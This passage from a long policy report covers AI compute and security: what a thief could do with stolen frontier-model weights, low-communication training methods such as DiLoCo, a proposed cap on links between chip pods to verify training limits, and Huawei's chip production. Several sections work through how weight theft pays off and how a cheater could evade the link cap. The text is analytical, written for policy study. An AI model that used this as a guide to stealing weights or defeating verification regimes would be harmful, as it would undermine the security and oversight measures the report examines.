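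The difference between the number of chips needed for training and for inference was even larger for someone who could buy H20s but not H100s. At the same utilization, the training run would take about 195,000 H20s, nearly seven times as many as with H100s. But a group of 32 H20s could read the weights and contexts in 12 milliseconds instead of 14, so 1,000 H20s could generate text for about as many copies of the stolen model as 1,000 H100s, though they would be much slower at reading prompts.

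The victim would still produce far more in total. The 29,000 chips used in training could run about 290,000 copies, 29 times as many as the thief could run. Greenblatt argues that if AI models do much of a country's research, that ratio may matter more than who trained the model.

### How long stolen weights stay useful

A stolen model loses value as better models appear. If the thief would have reached the same level in six months and needs two months to get the stolen model working, the thief gains four months of use. If export controls lengthened the lag to nine months, the gain would rise to seven. Training controls can therefore make theft more valuable by widening the gap between the stolen model and the thief's own models, and by making that gap last longer.

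A thief would keep the research progress made with a stolen model even after the model became outdated. AI 2027 estimates that Agent-1, the predecessor of Agent-2, could have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent if China had stolen it. Four months at that speed would produce up to two extra months of progress. This benefit depends on AI being able to do a large share of the research, and on the thief having enough chips for the experiments.

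Adapting the model takes skilled engineers, who have to write or modify the software that divides it among chips. The job is harder if the thief's chips come from a different manufacturer than the victim's. In AI 2027, DeepCent "scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently". This may be a serious obstacle for a criminal group, but it is a weak one for a company like DeepSeek, whose engineers had already worked around the limits of their own hardware. Greenblatt notes that China's more competitive AI industry probably shortens the time needed to adapt stolen models.

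Moderate changes to a stolen model need little computing power, as with DeepSeek-V3's post-training, and inference chips can generate the rollouts for reinforcement learning. But training a successor requires a large training cluster. A thief without one would have to steal each new generation, and the victim will probably improve its security after the first theft. In AI 2027, the Chinese leaders consider whether to steal Agent-1 right away or wait for a better model, knowing that they might get only one chance and that OpenBrain's security could improve while they wait. After the theft of Agent-2, they have to train their own models.

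A rival may also be able to narrow the gap without taking any weights, by using distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation raises O in the formula, so the thief would gain less from the original weights.

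### Algorithmic secrets

A thief might prefer to steal the methods used to make a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, calls these methods algorithmic insights. They include model designs, training techniques and ways to run models more efficiently. According to the report, a thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve several generations of models.

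Methods are also much harder to protect than weights, which are a large file that a developer can keep on a few closely watched servers. A method may exist in code, documents and the memories of many employees, and some of the most important can be explained in a short conversation. Dean estimates that around 1,000 people at a leading American company had broad access to such information in 2024. Dean assumes that a thief would want one kilobyte of secrets a month or two terabytes of weights, and calls this a difference of about a million times, but those figures differ by a factor of two billion.

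However, a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and staff to apply it. At the pace of algorithmic progress given earlier, a year of better methods cuts the computation needed to about a third. A developer that was a year behind and obtained all the missing methods might therefore repeat the 10²⁶-FLOP run with about 10,000 H100s instead of 29,000. Even with those methods, a developer with only 1,000 H100s would need nearly three years. The finished weights are more valuable than the methods to a developer that small, but the methods may be more valuable to one with 10,000 chips or more.

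Dean expects algorithmic secrets to be less secure than weights until late 2027. If a rival has already stolen the methods and has enough chips to use them, its own models will be better, so it has less to gain from stealing weights. If it lacks the chips, knowing the methods does little to reduce its need for the weights. AI 2027 makes a similar point about Russia, whose spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies but can't do much with them because Russia has no major AI project.

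### Rivals with plenty of chips

A rival with enough chips may still have a reason to steal. In the formula, the gain depends on the gap between the models multiplied by the number of inference chips, so even a small gap can be worth a lot to a rival with many chips. Suppose a rival has 10,000 chips and its own model produces 9.5 units of value per chip, compared with 10 for the stolen one. With the same cost of 500, its gain is 4,500, more than in any row of the table above. Lifting export controls could therefore increase the gain from theft, unless the rival caught up completely.

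Greenblatt thinks the United States would likewise steal models from DeepSeek or another Chinese company if that company took the lead and kept its models closed, even though the United States has far more computing power. Participants in Dean's second poll also thought spying would go both ways. For a government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to avoid spies, they estimated on average a 51 percent chance that an American project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, and a 32 percent chance that a Chinese one would.

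Theft is attractive to a developer that is behind, which may be due to weaker methods, worse data or a late start as well as a shortage of training chips. The case against controls on training chips is therefore strongest if those controls are the main cause of the gap and the rival would otherwise catch up. If the rival would remain behind anyway, more chips would mostly give it more capacity to run the models it stole.

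### Brundage's case for protecting weights

The formula also contains K, the cost and risk of theft, which a developer can raise regardless of export rules. Greenblatt is pessimistic about how much this will help in the next few years but still considers even small improvements important. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from capable states, or could do so only by slowing their research too much.

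Brundage accepts much of their case. Attackers need to succeed only once, and AI companies rely on complicated hardware and software from many suppliers. No leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none can accept security measures that would halve the speed of its research. Brundage also thinks it would cost too much to protect most algorithmic secrets.

But weights are easier to protect for two reasons. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so it can't leave a data center as easily as an idea can leave in someone's head. And hardly anyone needs the file itself, since customers and most researchers only need to send the model text and receive its answers. A developer can allow this while strictly limiting what else passes in or out. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which billions of people depend on but very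 few can access.

Secret methods could still leak under this plan. Brundage considers that tolerable because a method is only useful when run on computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Chip controls would limit what a rival could do with stolen methods, and better security for weights would keep it from stealing a trained model instead of training its own.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about one part of such a plan, strict limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some called these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously interfere with normal work.

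Brundage wants to make stealing weights much more expensive than recreating them. That would deter a rival that can buy the chips to train its own model. A rival that can't get those chips can't train its own, so it might still find an expensive theft worthwhile. Effective controls on training chips may therefore require better security than would be enough without them.

Security has improved since early 2025, but probably not to the level needed against a determined state. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts them at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Both are outside estimates, because companies don't publish the details of their defenses. The estimates fit Dean's forecast of SL3 for December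 2026.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets the goal of being highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but says the company can't guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to use some for inference soon. The company considers it plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top AI research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for a major hardening of its internal systems is July 1, 2027.

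## 2023–2026: attempts to train over slow links

In the training runs described so far, chips exchange data across the cluster at every step. Since 2023 several teams have trained models on groups of chips in separate places, with the groups exchanging results only once in many steps. If this works at the frontier, a developer could combine chips in different cities over ordinary internet connections, and limits on links would do even less to prevent training. The developer would still need the chips, and fast links within each group.

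### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It is a two-level form of data parallelism and works as follows:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. The site trains alone for H steps, called inner steps, with an ordinary optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights).
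3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything the site has learned in those H steps.
4. The sites average their differences, and a second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared model.
5. All sites copy the updated model and begin again.

For M sites:

average update = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

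If the outer optimizer only subtracted this average from the starting weights, the result would be the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also carries over part of the previous updates, which makes the model much better. The saving in traffic comes from two factors:

traffic per step = size of a full update ÷ (H × compression factor)

Suppose several clusters train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and each takes 4.1 seconds per step. With ordinary data parallelism, each cluster has to send 140 GB every 4.1 seconds, or about 270 gigabits per second (Gb/s). With 100 inner steps and 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, it sends 35 GB every 410 seconds, an average of 0.7 Gb/s, which is 400 times less.

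However, DiLoCo sends the whole update at once. This takes 280 seconds over a 1 Gb/s link, and a cluster that waited for it would be idle 40 percent of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, therefore splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips continue training.

### What the method costs

While the sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging doesn't fully correct this. Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this result is for a model of only 150 million parameters. They also cite a test with 1.1 billion parameters, in which the model was slightly worse with 125 inner steps between averagings and worse still with 500.

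Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralized one, but this extrapolates far beyond the handful of sites on which the trend was measured.

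Google's newer results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, compares training across eight groups of chips with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds about the same benchmark scores. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text tests when trained across the groups and 70.1 percent with ordinary training. The groups exchanged each fragment of the model every 24 steps, which gave their copies less time to drift apart than 500 steps would.

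In this version the groups don't wait for each other. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run, with the slowest group 18 percent behind the fastest. The resulting model was no worse than one from a run in which every group waited. This could help Chinese companies, which own many older chips, though the test model had only 2 billion parameters.

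The announcement of this work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. It reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, "more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods". The comparison seems to be with a run that stops to synchronize over the same slow links, not with training in one data center. The announcement also states that the new method keeps chips doing useful work 88 percent of the time when hardware fails often, compared with 27 percent for ordinary training. Both figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips. The 27 percent is for a run that halts at every failure, and the paper gives 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips.

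### The largest runs over the internet

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Sites | Links between sites | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | Internet | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not given | Internet | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 94.5% |
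| Google's 12B test (2026) | 12 billion | Not given | 4 regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Not given |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. A program tested whether each contribution reduced the model's error before accepting it. Each site trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged compressed updates with the others. Out of every 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept the rest and added them to later updates. The compressed updates used 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a compression factor of 146.

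The 94.5 percent is the share of time the chips spent computing and doesn't measure how well they used that time. The batch size and the length of a round imply that each B200 did about 500 trillion useful FLOP per second, or about 22 percent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek reached 35 percent on its H800s.

The link speeds are also hard to reconcile with the reported exchange time of 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second (Mb/s) would take well over two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mb/s would take another ten minutes. The chips would be computing only about 62 percent of the time, though the method would still be usable. The figures would roughly fit if the speed limits applied to each chip and not to each server.

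A more important limit is the size of the run. On average, 17 sites contributed at a time. If each had eight chips, that is about 135 B200s, fewer than fit into two of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. The model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scores 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Llama's 65.6 percent, but it trails Llama on several other tests. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent on MMLU. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, about what one would get by guessing.

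Each site also has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 GB, which fits in a server with eight B200s. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly 11,000 GB, or about 60 B200s with fast links between them at every site. Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralized training, instead splits the model's layers among sites and compresses the activations by a factor of up to 100, but its largest model has only 8 billion parameters.

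Adapting a finished model is easier than training one from scratch. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes further training of open models on consumer GPUs over the internet, with more than 40 times the throughput of uncompressed training. The factor is again large because uncompressed training works so badly over such links. But the result suggests that someone who obtained a model, openly or by theft, might be able to adapt it without a proper cluster.

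### Rollouts from scattered machines

Reinforcement learning suits slow links better, because the machines that generate rollouts only receive weights and send back text. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, these machines keep generating text while new weights are being sent, using a model that is often two to five training steps old.

In December 2025 Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized run of this kind. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 nodes to generate rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating rollouts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights, partly because the system discarded groups of rollouts with identical scores.

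A 500 Mb/s connection can carry INTELLECT-2's 64 GB of weights in 17 minutes, about as long as a round of rollouts usually takes, so a site can download the next version while it uses the current one. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a larger run with all the chips in one place. Training over slow links was possible, but the company apparently preferred not to do it when it had a choice.

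### How far this could scale

Epoch AI concludes that training frontier models over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to get enough chips this decade. At the end of 2025, their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B didn't change that ratio much. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

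To estimate how far decentralized training networks could grow, Epoch AI looks at earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4. Infrastructure worth as much as the Bitcoin network's, around $30 billion, would be enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI infers that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

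These comparisons cover volunteers and small companies, so they are less informative about a government that could order its companies to pool their chips. By Epoch AI's count, even the largest data center held less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power, so in principle there is a lot to pool. China would still be limited by its total number of chips.

### Large data centers joined by private fiber

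*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by a large company across its own clusters. The company can lay or lease fiber between them and exchange full gradients at every step, so it doesn't need DiLoCo and doesn't lose any quality.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives several examples of distributed training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple nearby data center buildings, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans to connect its AI data centers in different regions to train models across them. Companies do this mainly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place.

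Epoch AI also analyzes a much larger case, in which 23 sites totaling 10 gigawatts train a model with 72 trillion parameters over a 4,800 km fiber network. The sites would need about 5 seconds to process each batch. To exchange gradients in 0.22 seconds, they would need links of 6 million Gb/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fiber and switches would still cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to cover the distance, a negligible delay.

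Nobody has built this network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power. Still, the estimate suggests that distance is a minor obstacle for a developer with plenty of money and chips. This possibility matters more for export controls than the training runs over the internet do, and BIS included a clause on linked data centers in its November 2026 rule.

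### Capping the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose using slow links deliberately to help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI training. A data center could show that it isn't taking part in a large training run by wiring its chips with links too slow for it to do so efficiently.

In the paper's example, the chips are in pods of 128 H100s. Links run at full speed inside a pod but carry only 1 Mb/s in each direction between the pod and everything else. Inspectors and cameras would check the network equipment without needing to see any code, weights or data. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because even a hidden link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training.

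The cap would leave 128 chips sharing 0.00025 GB/s of bandwidth, counting both directions, while the October 2022 rule allowed a single chip just under 600 GB/s.

Scher and Thiergart base the figure on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters:

- In ordinary training, each pod sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s.
- For inference, a pod reads up to 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that takes 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s), about 1.5 million times less.
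- Low-communication training might need 100 times fewer exchanges, each 100 times smaller. This reduces the 131 GB/s to 13.1 megabytes per second.
- A cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, is about a hundredth of that, so training would take about 100 times as long. It is still enough for inference on text.

A pod could also train a model by itself, but slowly. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s would need two years to match DeepSeek-V3's training run and more than 60 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Splitting the model's layers among pods wouldn't help much. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cheater who did this and compressed the activations 100-fold would process 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Meta's cluster.

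Under the cap, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that allows full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that generate images or video might need an exemption. The scheme also requires inspectors to have physical access, so the United States could not simply impose it on chips it sells to China. Kulp and colleagues make a related proposal, in which manufacturers would build chips into fixed sets.

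### How better methods weaken the cap

The factor of 100 depends on how rarely pods can exchange updates and how small the updates can be. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for Llama 3.1 405B is 11 GB and takes 25 hours to send at 1 Mb/s. If a pod can compute while it sends, and the merged update that comes back is equally small, the slowdown is:

slowdown = time to send an update ÷ (H × time per step)

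| Inner steps between exchanges | Computing time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as in Covenant-72B | 3 minutes | About 480 times |
| 100 | 10 minutes | About 140 times |
| 500 | 52 minutes | About 30 times |

The methods of the largest internet run so far would therefore not get around the cap. Using 500 inner steps with the same compression would make the cap much less effective, but nobody has shown that this works for a model of that size. Cheaters could also save their exchanges for when the switch is open, but a pod would take about 28,000 steps in 48 hours, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiments.

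Scher and Thiergart think better methods probably won't fully close the gap between gradients and tokens, but they think regulators would have to adjust the limits over time. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise counts distributed training among the main threats to rules based on computing power. Distributed training also makes training harder to recognize, because each provider sees only part of the run.

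Rollouts are a more basic problem for the cap, because generating them is inference, which the cap is meant to permit. Suppose one pod updates the weights of Llama 3.1 405B while others generate rollouts for it. The link can bring in nearly 59,000 tokens per second, and the pod can learn from only about 21,000, so the cap doesn't limit the incoming text. Sending out new weights is harder, because if the other pods had to wait for the switch to open, their model could be up to two days old, much older than asynchronous training normally allows. The learning pod is also a bottleneck, because about three pods can generate as much text as it can learn from, unless it discards many of the attempts.

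None of this slows pods that use a fixed model to write training data for another model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if this kind of work made up most of the cost of training, the cap might do little to slow it.

The cap would also leave the holder of a stolen model free to run it. A pod has more than 10,000 GB of memory, enough for a model with several trillion parameters at 16 bits each. In the formula for the gain from theft, the cap acts almost like a control on training alone, which makes theft more attractive. But it would also make a model harder to steal from a capped pod. Copying Llama's weights out at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days, or about five if the thief could compress them to one bit per parameter. Scher and Thiergart think such compression is probably feasible. The operator would have to guard the weights most closely whenever the switch was open.

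## 2025–2026: what Chinese-made chips can train and serve

The methods in the previous section work over slow links, but Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relies on fast ones. Its chips are much weaker than NVIDIA's, so it connects more of them to work as one large machine. Chinese developers have trained several large models this way. But Huawei can't make enough chips, and the shortage affects inference as well as training, so it also limits what China could do with a stolen model.

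### Weaker chips in larger groups

Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, designed for prefill, uses slower memory that is easier to get. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has memory fast enough for decode. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI. Its figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth and links are about 15 and 20 percent higher, respectively, than NVIDIA's, which the first section uses. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the rated power of the 910C and the B300, the chip in NVIDIA's GB300 racks.

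| Per chip | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | NVIDIA B300 | NVIDIA Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Memory size | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Fast links, both directions | 800 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
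| Rated power | 700 W | Not given | Not given | 1,200 W | Not given |

An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so its figure compares 16-bit speeds. By this measure, the 950 is slower than the chip it replaces. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. But the 950 has faster links, handles the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek trains with, and supports the style of programming that NVIDIA's chips use.

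Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 910C chips across 16 racks, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Copper wires can carry data that fast only over short distances, so Huawei uses copper within each rack and optical fiber between racks. NVIDIA limits its fastest links to the 72 chips in one rack, which it can connect with copper alone.

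| System | Chips | Arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | 1,230 TB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 950DTs | 8,192 | 4,100 | 32,800 TB/s |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 580 TB/s |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 640 | 1,580 TB/s |

A CloudMatrix has 1.6 times the rated arithmetic speed of a GB300 rack and twice its rated memory bandwidth. But it uses more than five times as many chips, and its chips alone are rated to draw about 270 kilowatts, compared with 86 for the GB300 rack's 72 B300s. A Rubin rack has more than twice the CloudMatrix's rated arithmetic speed.

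The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. At this size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so it arranges the links in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the whole system. The 2,000 GB/s in the table is how fast one chip can exchange data with the whole network. Data going to a distant chip shares the upper levels with other traffic, and Huawei hasn't published how much those levels can carry. Its optical parts also use more power than copper and fail more often.

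Software can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic local. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and Zhejiang University, uses the same kind of hybrid sharding that sped up training on the B200 cluster. Each SuperPoD keeps its own copy of the model, so only gradients cross the slower network outside. In a test on 384 chips, a 505-billion-parameter model trained at 421,000 tokens per second, and exchanging weights and gradients took only 2.9 percent of the time. Fast links clearly help, but a test of this size can't show how well 8,192 chips would work together.

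### Memory, yield and software

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while NVIDIA will make 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is larger because NVIDIA's chips are much faster. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

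Memory bandwidth is the more useful measure for much of inference, and Huawei does slightly better on it. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 chips have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5 percent of NVIDIA's total.

The main obstacle in 2026 is the supply of HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets its memory is as follows.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
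|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling estimates are very uncertain and rest on unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

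To see what China could do without foreign memory, Epoch AI splits the production gap into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in performance per gigabyte of HBM

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| NVIDIA's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Resulting gap in arithmetic | About 200 times | About 100 times |
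| Resulting gap in memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in HBM narrows because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but the performance gap grows because NVIDIA's chips improve faster than Huawei's. These figures exaggerate Huawei's current disadvantage because they count only chips with Chinese-made HBM. When Epoch AI includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory, the 2026 gap in arithmetic performance is about 25-fold instead of 200-fold.

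Epoch AI doubts that China will catch up this decade. Even if China devoted 18 times as much manufacturing capacity to HBM, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what NVIDIA is likely to make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of NVIDIA's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimates, under which a hundredfold increase from 2026 would take Huawei to 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times NVIDIA's 2026 output.

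Huawei also has trouble making the processors. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and its best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the one NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's. If defects occur evenly across a wafer, the yield (the share of pieces that work) depends on their size:

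yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. With the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimeter piece would have a yield of only 12 percent. The same formula gives yields of about 18 percent for the 910C's pieces and about 35 percent for the 950's. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller 950 pieces, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working ones. Each 950 has a third less arithmetic speed than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would deliver about twice as much in total.

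This problem did not affect many 910Cs, because TSMC had made their processors. Huawei got about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, despite the export controls. A teardown of a 910C found a TSMC processor and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean. When Chinese developers describe a model as trained on domestic chips, the chips may therefore contain foreign parts that China can no longer easily buy.

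Huawei's software is also a problem. CANN, its counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA, came out about a decade after CUDA, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them adapt their training programs. According to Epoch AI, it also sent engineers to DeepSeek, which was trying to train a model called R2 on Ascends, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to the use of Huawei chips. Software may be the easiest of these problems to solve, because the shortage forces developers to use Ascends, and they help find the faults.

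### The Horinger data center

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, largely from satellite images, that the site holds Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs equivalent to 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

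Horinger has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data center had in August 2024, roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center has since doubled every seven months. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters in a year and a half.

Still, at 30 percent utilization, the site could finish the 10²⁶-FLOP training run from the earlier stolen-model example in about 48 days. Huawei would have to use every chip for that run, which would be difficult with two generations of chips in several buildings and would leave no chips for other work.

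### Pretraining on Ascends

Pretraining, the long initial run on trillions of tokens of text, is the most demanding stage for a cluster. Later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, usually need fewer chips, and much of the work resembles inference. Reports of models trained on Chinese chips often don't make clear which stages used those chips.

| Model | Stage | Parameters (active) | Chips | Reported result |
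|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | Pretraining | Not given | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% utilization |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | All stages | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Reportedly 50,000, type not named | No restarts from an earlier version |
| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | Pretraining | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Step times from a smaller test |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Post-training by a Huawei-led group | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Completed |
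| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Fine-tuning after release | Not given | 128 Ascend 910Cs | 800 steps, none skipped |

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, a newsletter analysis (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026), cites Huawei's figure of 30 percent for Pangu Ultra, close to the 31 percent the Swiss team reached with Apertus on NVIDIA hardware. Huawei knows its own chips best and had tuned the run carefully, so other developers may not do as well.

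The largest training run claimed for Chinese-made chips is that of LongCat-2.0, a model from Meituan, which is best known for food delivery. By the 6-FLOP rule, pretraining it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's description page, states that both training and deployment ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" but doesn't name the chip or say how many were used. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes a figure of more than 50,000 chips to the company. However, xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces that figure to Chinese media and says Meituan has never officially confirmed it.

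Tech Buzz China and Cunningham make a good case that the chip was not the 910C, which Chinese media often name. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB, while the 910C has 128 GB. The description fits the older 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar chip from another company. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days, assuming 30 percent utilization while the chips are working and some time lost to failures.

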